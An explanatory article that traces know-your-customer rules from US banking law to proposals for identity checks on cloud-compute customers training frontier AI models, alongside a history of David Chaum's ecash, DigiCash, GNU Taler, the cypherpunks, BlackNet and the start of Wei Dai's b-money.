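# From anonymous digital cash to know-your-customer rules for cloud compute

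## What identity checks, untraceable money and rented computing are

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are, before or while it serves them. Most people encounter these rules at a bank, which asks for a name, an address and a passport because anti-money-laundering (AML) laws make financial firms identify customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. From 2023, researchers who were worried about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) asked governments to extend the same kind of check to cloud companies, whose biggest customers rent enough computing power to train the most capable AI models.

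In the 1980s and 1990s, some cryptographers and programmers tried to build money that no bank or state could trace, and they opposed laws that made banks identify their customers. Some of the people who later called for identity checks on cloud customers came from circles that overlapped with theirs.

### Untraceable, pseudonymous and identified dealings

A purchase is untraceable if nobody can link it to the buyer or to the buyer's other purchases. Buying a newspaper with coins is an example. The seller cannot name the buyer and, unless they remember the buyer's face, cannot tell whether the same person came in yesterday.

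A numbered loyalty card that a shop hands out without asking for a name makes purchases pseudonymous. The shop can see that the holder of card 48213 buys cat food every Friday, and it can build up a detailed history of purchases, but it does not know who the holder is. If the holder uses the card even once for a home delivery, the shop can link a name and address to every purchase already on file.

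A bank transfer is identified, meaning that the bank has tied the account to a legal name and records who paid whom, how much and when.

How traceable a payment is depends on who is trying to trace it. A shop that takes a card payment may see little more than a card number, while the bank that issued the card sees its customer's name. With ecash, the digital money that the cryptographer David Chaum designed, the bank issued the money but could not trace it to the person who spent it. Coins have always allowed something similar, but they are heavy and change hands in person, which limits how much anyone can move. A good part of the later dispute over digital money arose because it has no such limit.

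### What a KYC check consists of

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business collects details about a customer, verifies them, keeps a record, and refuses or reports the customer if something is wrong. US banks take all four steps under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. A customer identification program (CIP) is a firm's written procedure for collecting and verifying its customers' identities.

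Before it opens an account, the bank must collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can give the number of a passport or of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph.

The bank can verify a customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It may check documents, such as a driver's licence or passport for a person, or articles of incorporation or a business licence for a company. It may also verify identity without documents, for instance by comparing the customer's information with a credit bureau's files or a public database. The bank must form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. That standard is well short of certainty, and it lets the bank check more thoroughly where it sees more risk, such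 as when a customer never appears in person. The bank must also check the name against any lists of known or suspected terrorists that the US Treasury has designated for this purpose.

The bank also keeps the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. It keeps its notes on how it verified those details for five years after making the notes. If a customer has an account for twenty years, the bank holds their identifying details for twenty-five years.

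Finally, the bank needs written procedures for when it can't verify a customer's identity. These cover when to turn the customer away, what the customer may do with the account while checks continue, when to close the account, and when to send the government a suspicious activity report.

After a bank opens an account, a neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to keep monitoring the account for suspicious transactions. The customer information the bank maintains must also cover beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company that holds an account. Without that requirement, a money launderer could register a new company with faultless papers and let the company pass the check.

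These checks attach a real name to a customer's later conduct, so investigators have somewhere to start, and the customer knows it. The bank still can't tell what the customer intends, since a fraudster with a genuine passport gets through the first two steps as easily as anyone else.

The Bank Secrecy Act has required US banks to keep records and file reports since 1970. Banks meet these requirements mainly through two kinds of report, one on currency transactions and the other on suspicious activity, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of the manual for bank examiners at the FDIC, the US deposit insurer.

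### Why the duty falls on an intermediary

Legislators turn to intermediaries because the people a state most wants to hear from would not comply if everyone had to declare their own payments. Intermediaries are businesses, such as banks, currency exchanges and cloud companies, that stand between users and something they want. They are far fewer than users and easier to inspect. They usually hold much of the relevant information already, since they have to bill their customers, and they can withhold the service.

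Banking is only one example. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to airlines, which must keep records on passengers, verify their identities and deny boarding in certain cases, and to telecom companies, which some governments require to store information about customers' activities for a set time. The paper proposes a similar role for compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. It argues in part that governments now depend heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and that those companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts.

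The intermediary pays for identity checks, and many honest customers hand over their identity documents so that investigators can find a few dishonest ones. A firm that faces penalties for serving the wrong person also has reason to turn away anyone who looks doubtful. The method depends on there being an intermediary that has information to give investigators. Coins that pass from hand to hand involve no third party, and although ecash involved a bank, the bank could not have told the police where a customer's money went.

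### Renting computing power

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the renting of servers, storage or networks on which customers run software of their own choice. This gives them more control than chatbot users, who use a finished product and leave the company behind it to decide what it does. IaaS customers also don't have to maintain the machines, as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains. In that document, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

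Cloud companies have not traditionally asked customers much about who they are. When the US government asked for comments on the subject in 2021, respondents said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment. The provider may therefore know only a customer's email address, but the payment card was often issued by a bank that has done its own identity check.

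However, the trail is easy to break. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained that hackers who used rented servers for an attack could quickly move to new ones. They could also go through a reseller, a firm that rents computing power from a provider and rents it on to others. A foreign reseller might keep no record of its customers' identities, in which case a court order would produce nothing useful. In a comparable situation, a bank may rely on another institution's identity checks only if that institution is federally regulated and certifies every year that it has an AML programme.

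Hacking needs few servers, but training a large AI model needs a great many because it involves so much arithmetic. In this setting, people usually call computing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. People often confuse the two because their abbreviations are similar.

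A training run is the process that produces a model. The developer starts with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which at first are more or less random. A program feeds the network a piece of text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It does this over and over, through trillions of words. A common rule of thumb for language models gives the total:

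compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The largest runs have gone well past that. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, took 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10¹⁹), a New York Times figure cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, took almost 10²⁷, over 50 million times as many, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). Both numbers rest on estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which also finds that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A standard laptop would need 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ operations, according to Transformer's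 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

Specialised chips shorten this, but a single chip would still take far too long. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure for good current hardware, would need 10¹² seconds for such a run, or roughly 32,000 years. With 100,000 of them working together, it would take about 116 days. The real run was on that scale. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described Astra as OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training.

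A developer with fewer chips can make up for it by training for longer, but only up to a point. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first. Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run that makes economic sense is around nine months, with a wide margin of error. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model therefore needs a huge number of chips at once, and few organisations have them. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator looking for an intermediary has few companies to consider.

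Many AI developers rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips owned by their parent companies. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover that arrangement too, so that a company cannot avoid them by calling its use of its own data centres internal.

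An identity check would reveal nothing new about any of these firms, since providers already know them, as Microsoft knows OpenAI. The case for KYC in the cloud has to depend on customers the provider does not already know well, such as a newly formed company with an unclear owner or a buyer who comes through a reseller abroad.

### The people involved

The cypherpunks, members and allies of a mailing list founded in 1992, promoted cryptography as a way to protect privacy from states and companies. Many wrote software as well as manifestos, and untraceable money was one of their favourite projects.

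The Extropians were techno-optimists of the 1990s who expected science to overcome ageing and other human limits, and most of them disliked government. Several cypherpunks wrote on the Extropian mailing list, as did some people who later gave early warnings about advanced AI.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. Its members disagree about how likely such harm is and what to do about it, and a fair number work for the companies that build these systems.

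People who distrusted identity rules may have come to support them, or different people with different worries may have taken up the subject. The strongest evidence of a change of mind would be the same person writing against identity checks at banks in the 1990s and in favour of them at cloud companies thirty years later. Membership of the same mailing list is much weaker evidence, since list members argued with one another constantly. Someone could also hold both views without having changed their mind, because the bank rules apply to practically anyone who opens an account, whereas Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

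## David Chaum's ecash and the company DigiCash

David Chaum published a way to pay by computer without leaving a trail almost a decade before the cypherpunks started their mailing list. He worried about the matching of records. In *Security Without Identification* (1985), he pointed out that companies and public bodies already exchanged computer files about people, and that they could link one file to another using only a name and a date of birth. A computer could then work out someone's habits, whereabouts and friends from ordinary purchases. He called this a "dossier society" and expected people to change their behaviour simply because they didn't know who might see the files.

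Payments made records easy to match, because everything a person buys from one account carries the same account number. Chaum expected people to use such accounts for more and more of daily life. His 1985 examples included pay television, electricity meters wired to billing computers and sensors in toll roads. In his 1992 Scientific American article *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, he wrote that records of phone calls, card purchases, magazine subscriptions and taxes already amounted to a single dossier on each person's life.

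Chaum was also concerned about fraud. His *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983) argued that the design of electronic payments would affect both privacy and crime, and that a good system should address both. The usual response to bad cheques and stolen cards was to check identities more often and link more databases, which added to the dossiers kept on customers. Chaum wanted to prevent customers from cheating the bank without letting the bank monitor them, so ecash had a bank at its centre. His 1985 paper also sketched credentials that people could show without giving a name. Other people later gave digital cash a more rebellious purpose.

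### How a bank signs a coin it cannot see

Chaum explained the idea using an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer puts a blank slip of paper into the envelope and hands it to the bank. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and stamps the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the stamp onto the slip. The customer takes the slip out and spends it. When a shop brings the slip in, the bank recognises its stamp and pays, but it stamped many envelopes that day and can't tell which one held this slip.

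In the real system the slip is a number and the stamp is a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the bank can make. Chaum used RSA, a signature method named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The bank publishes two numbers, a modulus n and an exponent e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic is modulo n, which means dividing by n and keeping the remainder. The bank signs a number by raising it to the power d. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives back the original number.

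A toy bank might use n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. The two exponents cancel because 55 = 5 × 11, and 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. A customer who wants a coin with the number 12 goes through these steps:

1. To blind the coin, the customer picks a secret random number, the blinding factor, in this case 2. They cube it to get 8 and multiply: 12 × 8 = 96, which leaves 41 modulo 55. They send 41 to the bank.
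2. To sign, the bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and raises 41 to the power 27. The result modulo 55 is 46, which it sends back.
3. To unblind, the customer divides 46 by the blinding factor 2 and gets 23. This is the bank's signature on 12, although the bank has seen neither number.
4. To verify, the shop cubes 23. The answer is 12,167, or 221 × 55 + 12, so the remainder is 12. The signature fits the coin.

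In general, for a coin m and a blinding factor r:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × rᵉᵈ = mᵈ × r (modulo n)

Dividing by r leaves mᵈ, the ordinary signature on m.

When the shop deposits the coin, the bank sees 12 and 23 for the first time. Its withdrawal records hold only 41 and 46. Suppose two other customers withdrew a coin on the same day, and the bank signed 18 as 17 for one of them and 13 as 7 for the other. For each withdrawal, the bank can calculate which blinding factor would have led to this coin:

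| Number the bank saw | Signature it returned | Blinding factor that would give coin 12 with signature 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 46 | 2 |
| 18 | 17 | 39 |
| 13 | 7 | 29 |

Each withdrawal has exactly one factor that would match it to the coin. Since the customers chose their factors at random, the bank has no reason to prefer one withdrawal to another. A faster computer would not help, because the numbers contain no further information about who withdrew the coin.

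The bank's protection is weaker than the customer's. Anyone who can split n into its two prime factors can work out d and counterfeit coins, but still could not trace anyone's old payments. Factoring 55 takes a moment, but factoring the numbers DigiCash used was far out of reach. Schoenmakers (1997), who worked at the company, reported in *Basic Security of the ecash Payment System* that they had at least 768 bits, or about 230 decimal digits.

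The toy version also lets a forger start from the signature, say 7, cube it to get 13, and present 13 as a coin that the bank had signed. Real coin numbers therefore had to follow a pattern that a forger cubing random numbers would have practically no chance of producing. In Chaum's 1985 design, the second hundred digits repeated the first hundred, and DigiCash used a more elaborate pattern.

The bank also needed to know how much to charge for a coin it couldn't see, so it used a different exponent for each value. In Schoenmakers's example, exponent 3 stands for half a cent, 5 for one cent, 7 for two cents, and so on up to 41 for $10.24. The bank charged $10.24 for a $10.24 signature whatever the envelope contained, so a customer who submitted nonsense lost the money.

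Schoenmakers points out that a lasting pseudonym would not have been enough, since the bank could then have linked a customer's payments to one another, as a shop can with a numbered loyalty card. Ecash coins had no number in common, so the bank could not link payments this way. Chaum noted that tracing would still be easy if money left one account at the moment it reached another, so he had customers withdraw coins first and keep them until they wanted to buy something.

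### Stopping people from spending a coin twice

Digital coins are numbers, so they are much easier to copy than banknotes. The simplest protection against someone spending a copy is for the shop to contact the bank during the sale. The bank checks the signature, looks up the coin number in a list of coins already spent, and accepts the coin only if it isn't there. DigiCash used this method. The customer's software encrypted the coins so that only the bank could read them, which kept the shop or an eavesdropper from stealing them. The list of spent coins grew with every sale, so the bank was to replace its coins every six months or so and eventually discard the old lists. Schoenmakers estimated that a one-gigabyte disk could hold around 100 million coin numbers if the bank kept the numbers short.

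In the late 1980s, calling the bank for every small purchase was expensive. In *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (1990), Chaum, Fiat and Naor designed a coin that a shop could accept without calling the bank. The coin would reveal its owner's identity only if the owner spent it twice.

The scheme hides the customer's account number in pieces. Suppose Alice's binary account number is 1011. She picks a random string, 0110, and makes a second string, 1101, that differs from the first wherever her account number has a 1. Either string alone is random, but anyone who has both can compare them and read off 1011.

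Alice prepares many such pairs, each with a fresh random string, and sends them to the bank in blinded form. The bank makes her open a random half and checks that they contain her real account number. It then signs the remaining pairs as a single coin, without seeing their contents. If Alice had put false numbers into many of the pairs, the bank would almost certainly have opened one of the false ones.

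When she pays, the shop randomly chooses which of the two strings in each pair she must reveal. The shop later passes her answers to the bank, which learns nothing from only one string of each pair. If she spends a copy of the coin at another shop, that shop makes its own random choices. For any pair where the two shops chose differently, the bank receives both strings, which together reveal her account number. With twenty pairs in the coin, two shops would make identical choices about once in a million times.

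Chaum and colleagues found ways to cheat this scheme and fixed them. Alice could pay Bob and then tell a dishonest shopkeeper, Charlie, her answers, so that both men sent the bank the same record. The bank would know that one of them was lying but not which, and it could not trace Alice. To prevent this, they gave each shop its own fixed pattern of choices, plus some random ones. The bank could also frame Alice, because it knew her account number and could make up the incriminating halves. They therefore had Alice sign some of the data at withdrawal, so that the bank could prove its case only with secrets she had actually revealed.

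The offline scheme can identify a cheat only after the second payment, when the cheat may have emptied the account and left, whereas the online check stops that payment. In 1997 Schoenmakers still described offline ecash as a future extension that would use smart cards. But the scheme did show that a bank could identify people who broke a rule without recording what everyone else did, at least for a rule as easy to check mechanically as "spend each coin once".

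### Ecash hid the payer but not the payee

A shop could not spend the coins it received and had to deposit them at the bank. The customer's software wrote the shop's identity into the payment, so the coins could go only into that shop's account. The bank therefore knew how much the shop took and when. For tax purposes this resembled card income, and sales were harder to hide than those made in paper money. People also could not safely pass coins to each other, because the recipient could not tell, without asking the bank, whether the giver had kept a copy.

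The payer could also choose to give up secrecy. If Alice told the bank the number of a coin she had paid, the bank could tell her whose account it had gone into. Chaum thought this would make ecash unattractive for bribes and extortion, since anyone who took such a payment would depend on the payer's silence. It would also make stolen coins useless once the owner had reported their numbers. These protections don't help when both parties are happy with the transaction, as with a drug dealer and a regular customer.

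Ecash had a mixed effect on money laundering. Criminals still had to get their money into a bank account before they could withdraw ecash, and the bank could apply its usual identity checks there. The bank could also see large withdrawals and deposits, but could not connect them. An investigator with access to a suspect's account could not find out what the suspect had bought, and one who suspected a shop could not get a list of its customers. A dishonest shopkeeper could invent sales and pay for them with their own ecash, and the bank could not tell whether the payments came from one customer or fifty.

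The mathematics could also have hidden the payee. In a variation that Chaum described in 1985, intended for wages and refunds, a worker prepares a blinded coin and gives it to the employer, who has the bank sign it and charge the employer's account. The worker then unblinds the coin and deposits it, and the employer and the bank cannot find the worker's account even by working together. Other cryptographers saw that a blackmailer could use the same method by forcing a victim to have the blinded coins signed, and some proposed trustees who could lift anonymity in such cases. DigiCash's system let users return unspent coins to the bank without naming a shop, but only up to the amount they had withdrawn, which limited how many coins from other people they could cash in.

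### DigiCash, 1990 to 1998

In the late 1980s Chaum led the cryptography group at CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. The most detailed account of his company, DigiCash, is Next! Magazine's unfriendly *How DigiCash Blew Everything* (1999), which dates its founding to 21 April 1990, though others say 1989. The company grew out of a project on automatic road tolls for the Dutch public works department, which shelved the system and went on reading number plates. For some years most of DigiCash's income came from a smart card for closed systems, while Chaum and his family put in at least a few million of their own money, according to former employees.

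Ecash reached the public in 1994 as a trial. DigiCash gave 10,000 volunteers 100 "cyberbucks" each to spend on digital trinkets, as American Banker's *Money Creators* reported, and Chaum was pleased that a single desktop computer with a 486 processor could serve them all. In 1995 Mark Twain Bank of St. Louis began to issue ecash in dollars, the only US bank that ever did. Banks abroad also took licences, including Deutsche Bank, Den norske Bank, Bank Austria and Advance Bank of Australia, but none got beyond a pilot, according to American Banker's *Electronic Commerce Bankrupt Digicash to Seek Financing New Allies*.

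The St. Louis trial lasted three years and attracted 5,000 customers and about 300 merchants. Mercantile Bancorp, which bought Mark Twain in 1997, ended the trial in September 1998. By then the customers held "significantly less" than $100,000 in total, so the average balance was under $20. Only a fifth of the customers lived in the eight Midwestern states where Mercantile did business, and the rest were on the two coasts.

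In early 1997 DigiCash raised 16 million guilders, a little over $8 million, from investors, and Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became its chairman. Michael Nash, who had worked for Visa, became chief executive, and the headquarters moved from Amsterdam to Palo Alto, California. At its peak DigiCash employed about 50 people. It filed for bankruptcy in November 1998. A group of entrepreneurs bought its software and 16 patents and in May 1999 formed eCash Technologies, as American Banker's *Digicash Idea Finds New Life in More Flexible eCash* reports. That firm also failed to establish ecash, and InfoSpace bought it in 2002.

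Former employees mostly blamed Chaum for DigiCash's troubles. Raymond Stofberg, who handled the company's finances until August 1996, told Next! Magazine that Chaum refused to sign a deal worth about 20 million guilders with the Dutch bank ING on the day of the signing, when eight ING people were in the room. When Visa offered to invest $40 million, Chaum reportedly asked for $75 million. Microsoft wanted to put ecash into every copy of Windows 95 for a rumoured $100 million, but Chaum held out for a dollar or two per copy. In March 1996 eleven senior employees told him they would leave if he didn't. Much of this comes from people with a grievance, several of them anonymous. The article's author is unknown, and its English translator did not guarantee its accuracy. Bankers also had doubts. American Banker's *Digicash Eager to Reap Latent Ecash Harvest* mentions that Chaum never lost his reputation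 as "a somewhat loopy privacy fanatic".

Larry Kirschner of Mercantile, one of the bankers who had run the trial, said that ecash had been unprofitable from the moment his bank inherited it, because people already used credit cards on the internet and felt safe doing so. If a thief used their card, the card company usually bore the loss. Richard Crone of CyberCash, a competitor, called DigiCash "a payment type in search of an application". Chaum said that he could not get enough merchants to attract customers, or enough customers to attract merchants, and that ordinary web users were hard to interest in privacy. The consultant David Stewart blamed the design. Because the bank had to approve every coin, an ecash payment needed authorisation, much as a credit card payment did, and ecash did not work in physical shops.

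The fate of DigiCash's competitors supports the view that it failed for lack of demand. ESJ's *Boom then Bust* (1999) reported that First Virtual had sold off its electronic cash customers and turned to e-mail, and that CyberCash's shares had fallen from $63.50 to around $13. These firms had different managers and designs from DigiCash, and they too lost to the credit card. A deal with Microsoft might have broken the deadlock between merchants and customers, so Chaum's stubbornness could have lost the company its best chance, but it does not explain why 5,000 people who had gone to the trouble of opening an account kept so little money in it.

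None of these explanations involves a government ban. Ecash remained so small that no state had to decide whether to tolerate millions of people making payments that a bank couldn't trace.

### GNU Taler

GNU Taler, a free software payment system first released in 2016, also uses blind signatures. Its designers wanted to hide the payer but not the payee, and presented this as an advantage. *Enabling Secure Web Payments with GNU Taler*, by Burdges, Dold and colleagues, describes a system that keeps customers anonymous but lets the state easily learn who the merchant is and what the contract was, so that it can collect income or sales tax.

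In Taler, a customer transfers ordinary money to an exchange, a company that acts as the bank in Chaum's design, and withdraws blindly signed coins into a wallet on a phone or in a browser. When the customer spends the coins, the merchant deposits them at the exchange, which immediately checks that they haven't been spent before and then pays the merchant by bank transfer. The exchange learns how much each customer withdraws and how much each merchant takes in, but not who paid whom. Customers don't need the exact amount, because Taler gives change in new coins that nobody can link to the old ones. Burdges and colleagues warn that a delivery address or an internet connection can still reveal the buyer.

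For years Taler existed mostly in trials, including one with a snack machine at a Swiss university. In May 2025, with version 1.0, Taler Operations AG began running it legally in Swiss francs. GNU Taler (2025) called this a public beta, mainly because no shops accepted it yet. The company belongs to a self-regulatory body that the Swiss financial regulator recognises, but the regulator does not supervise the company directly, according to It's FOSS's *Digital Payment System GNU Taler Gets Green Light to Operate in Switzerland*. Version 1.1, announced in October (GNU Taler, 2025), let Swiss merchants accept payments without running their own server. By February 2026 the developers were preparing for the bank Magnet to introduce the system (GNU Taler, 2026).

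Progress in the euro area has been slower. EU law treats Taler's coins as electronic money, which only a bank or a specially licensed firm may issue. The German bank GLS had agreed to issue them but withdrew in January 2026, for reasons it described as unrelated to Taler. GNU Taler's *Getting ready to operate Taler in Germany* (2026) announced that the project was founding a company in Bochum to issue the coins instead. The company must first apply for a licence from BaFin, the German financial regulator.

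## The cypherpunks' case against identified payments

While Chaum was negotiating with banks, a group of programmers in Silicon Valley took up his ideas, and some wanted to go much further than he did. At their founding meeting in September 1992, the engineer Timothy May read out a one-page text, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992). May says he wrote it in 1988 and gave copies to like-minded people at two conferences that year.

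In *The Cyphernomicon*, his guide to the cypherpunks' ideas, May (1994) wrote that their mailing list had 500 to 700 members, many of them students or programmers. He said that many members were radical libertarians and a few were socialists. The list had no leader or agreed programme, and May said he spoke only for himself.

The cypherpunks opposed payments that carry a name because they believed that payment records reveal how a person lives and that whoever holds the records will sooner or later pass them on. They thought cryptography, unlike the law, could be trusted to prevent this. The programmer Hal Finney came closest to setting out the whole argument in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, which the magazine Extropy published in 1993.

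### What payment records reveal and who gets to see them

Like Chaum, Finney began with the matching of records from different databases. May gave the example of a car park. A driver who pays cash for a ticket leaves no trace, whereas a system that bills drivers by number plate records where they were and when. May believed that police agencies wanted to link such systems to their own files to find fugitives and parents who owed child support.

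This first claim is hard to dispute. People who defend identity checks also rely on it, because records help investigators only if they reveal something.

Eric Hughes, who ran the mailing list, argued in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993 that the records would spread because each party to a deal remembers it and can talk about it. A law could forbid such talk, but Hughes valued free speech even more than privacy, so the only remedy he saw was to tell the other party as little as possible. A shop that sells a magazine for cash doesn't need to know who the buyer is, and an e-mail provider needs to know only where a message is going and how much the customer owes. Hughes also expected companies and governments to share what they knew about people because they gained by it. Finney gave the example of the US tax authority, which already matched databases to catch evaders.

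It is less clear how easily the state could get payment records in the 1990s. In *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet*, May (1997) conceded that American shops did not have to report their customers' identities, and that the government could subpoena card and cheque records but did not receive them automatically. This was much milder than constant surveillance, but subpoenaing one suspect's payment records still required someone to have kept records of everyone's payments.

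### Why they preferred cryptography to privacy law

Finney considered the obvious legal remedy, a rule that people may use information only for the purpose for which they collected it, and gave three reasons against it.

He thought the rule almost impossible to enforce, because information is so easy to collect and use. That shows only that many people would break it, as they break most laws. He also expected the government to exempt itself. This is his best point about payments, because the state that writes the privacy law also writes the reporting duties of banks. He said Extropians would also find it unacceptable that the rule restricts what private individuals may do with information, but readers who weren't libertarians had no reason to be persuaded by that.

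May added that a country's data law doesn't apply abroad. A firm in Belize could keep credit records for longer than US law allowed, and American lenders and landlords could buy them through an untraceable market. He recommended this, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because the cryptography that can prevent new records from being created would also protect people who trade in old ones. A tenant who had missed payments long ago would lose the protection of the law and could not find out who had sold the file, because the seller would be untraceable too.

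Finney described the technical remedy in three layers. Encryption hides a message's contents, and remailers, which forward e-mail after removing the sender's address, hide who sent it. For more protection, the sender encrypts the message once for each remailer in a chain. Each remailer can remove only its own encryption, which reveals the next address, so the sender stays hidden as long as one remailer in the chain is honest. Digital cash is the last layer, and Finney thought it pointless without the others, since an ordinary e-mail containing a coin would show who was paying whom.

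Hughes promised that the cypherpunks would write this software themselves and give it away. He argued that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system. Ecash was mathematically sound, but it depended on a bank and was not widely dispersed.

Anonymous digital cash also needed customers. Hughes admitted that people have privacy only as far as others cooperate. In *Digital Cash & Privacy*, a message to the list, Finney predicted that the convenience of cards would overcome most people's worries, and May wrote in 1994 that there was no great demand for private payments. DigiCash's American trial confirmed that demand was weak.

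### Private purchases and untaxable income

In the same message Finney outlined a system he wanted, in which a bank would give a customer credit, much as a card company does. The customer would draw it as digital cash and pay the bill by cheque each month. As with ecash, the bank would not see where the customer spent it. Finney thought this could be as legal as a credit card. He didn't know whether people could use it for tax evasion or gambling, but said that was not its purpose.

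A bank could have run its usual identity checks on every customer of such a system. Finney objected to the record of purchases, and his plan still let the bank know who its customers were. Hughes defined privacy as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself, and wanted people to be able to prove who they were when they wished. Neither his manifesto nor Finney's Extropy article mentions the rules on who may open a bank account.

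But the cypherpunks were also radical. Hughes deplored any regulation of cryptography and did not much care whether others approved of the group's software. Finney mentioned, without objecting, a prediction that electronic money would first succeed on a black market.

In his manifesto, May predicted that untraceable dealings would change the state's ability to tax and control the economy. In a post that discussed using technology to bypass laws and eventually overthrow national governments, May (1993) told anyone frightened by such talk that the list was probably not for them. He wrote in the *Cyphernomicon* that many cypherpunks were explicitly anti-democratic, and in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, a 1995 paper, he expected tax avoidance to be a major attraction of "Swiss banks in cyberspace". He saw the growth of money laundering as a hopeful trend.

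These aims required a different kind of money from ecash, which left a shop's takings open to tax. May wanted to hide the payee as well as the payer, and he complained that Chaum was moving towards a "banker-friendly" system. He put his hopes in work by Ian Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, which would let anyone act as a mint and pass coins to others without a special class of shops.

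May also disliked Chaum's offline coins, which revealed the name of anyone who spent them twice. Alice could pay Bob with a coin and then quickly spend it again before he did. Bob would look like the cheat, and the coin would reveal his name.

By 1997 May was arguing that societies had to choose between unrestricted digital cash and a total state, with no middle ground. Yet ecash was a middle ground, and a bank in St. Louis was running it at the time. May's forecasts were more moderate. He thought it far-fetched that large numbers of people would receive untraceable salaries within the next decade or two, and he expected any major effect on taxes to take decades.

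### BlackNet

In 1993 May designed a demonstration of a market that no state could police. He called it BlackNet, and it offered to trade in secrets of every kind. It used encryption, remailers and a message pool, which is a public forum that so many computers copy in full that nobody can tell which reader a message is for. Each trader had a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner could read. A deal would begin like this:

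1. A buyer sends a notice to the pool through a chain of remailers, saying what they want and giving a public key.
2. A seller encrypts an offer with that key, adds a public key of their own, and sends it to the pool in the same way.
3. The buyer downloads everything in the pool, as other readers do, and decrypts the one message that the key fits.
4. They go on negotiating through the pool, and neither learns the other's name or address.

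Someone leaked the plan to the cypherpunk list, and someone else forwarded it to several dozen internet newsgroups. Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, warned its employees to report any contact with BlackNet. May admitted soon afterward that he had written the plan. He said nobody had used BlackNet for espionage, though someone had offered to sell him information about the CIA's interest in African diplomats in Washington.

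BlackNet showed that strangers could find each other and bargain in secret, but it had no untraceable way to pay, so they could not yet complete a sale.

May was frank about the crimes that anonymous payment would make easier. In his manifesto he had predicted a trade in national secrets and stolen goods, and "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". In 1997 he explained that extortionists usually run their greatest risk when they collect the money, and with digital cash they would never have to collect it in person. He argued that a national ban would achieve little, because the victim could go abroad to get digital cash even if only one country still had a bank that issued it. He added that people who try to hire a killer often end up talking to the FBI, and that anonymous contact and payment would remove most of that danger.

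May defended untraceable money anyway, mainly by comparing it to locked doors and drawn curtains, which also hide crimes but which free societies don't ban. Nor do they put cameras in every home. But police with a warrant can break down a door, and they can't recover the name behind a blinded coin. May regarded this as a strength, so he was asking for considerably more privacy than a locked house provides.

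He also pointed to people endangered by their own governments, such as a woman whose country bans information about birth control. This is a better argument, though a system like Finney's, which hides purchases and leaves income visible, would serve many of them. He wrote in the *Cyphernomicon* that some people would die in contract killings, but that readers could console themselves that wars and state terrorism had killed more. The comparison helps his case only if untraceable money would reduce state violence, and he gave no evidence that it would.

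A real market of roughly this kind appeared later with Silk Road, a website where people bought and sold drugs using Bitcoin. Zajacz (2022) studied how its operator, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, tried to protect traders from one another and the market from the state. Roberts found no way to protect the site's administrators from extortion.

### Wei Dai's b-money

In *b-money* (1998), the cryptographer Wei Dai addressed the problem of money without a bank. Dai admired May's idea of a community in which violence is impossible because nobody can link members to their names or locations. Such a community would still need money and a way to enforce contracts, which governments or the institutions they sponsor had always supplied.

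In Dai's first design, every member keeps a copy of a ledger that shows how much money each pseudonym owns. A pseudonym is a public key. To pay Bob, Alice broadcasts a signed message saying that she gives his key a certain sum. If she has enough money, everyone updates their copy of the ledger. Members create money by solving computing problems that have no other use. If a solution takes 100 hours of computing, and those hours cost as much as three standard baskets of goods, the solver receives three units.

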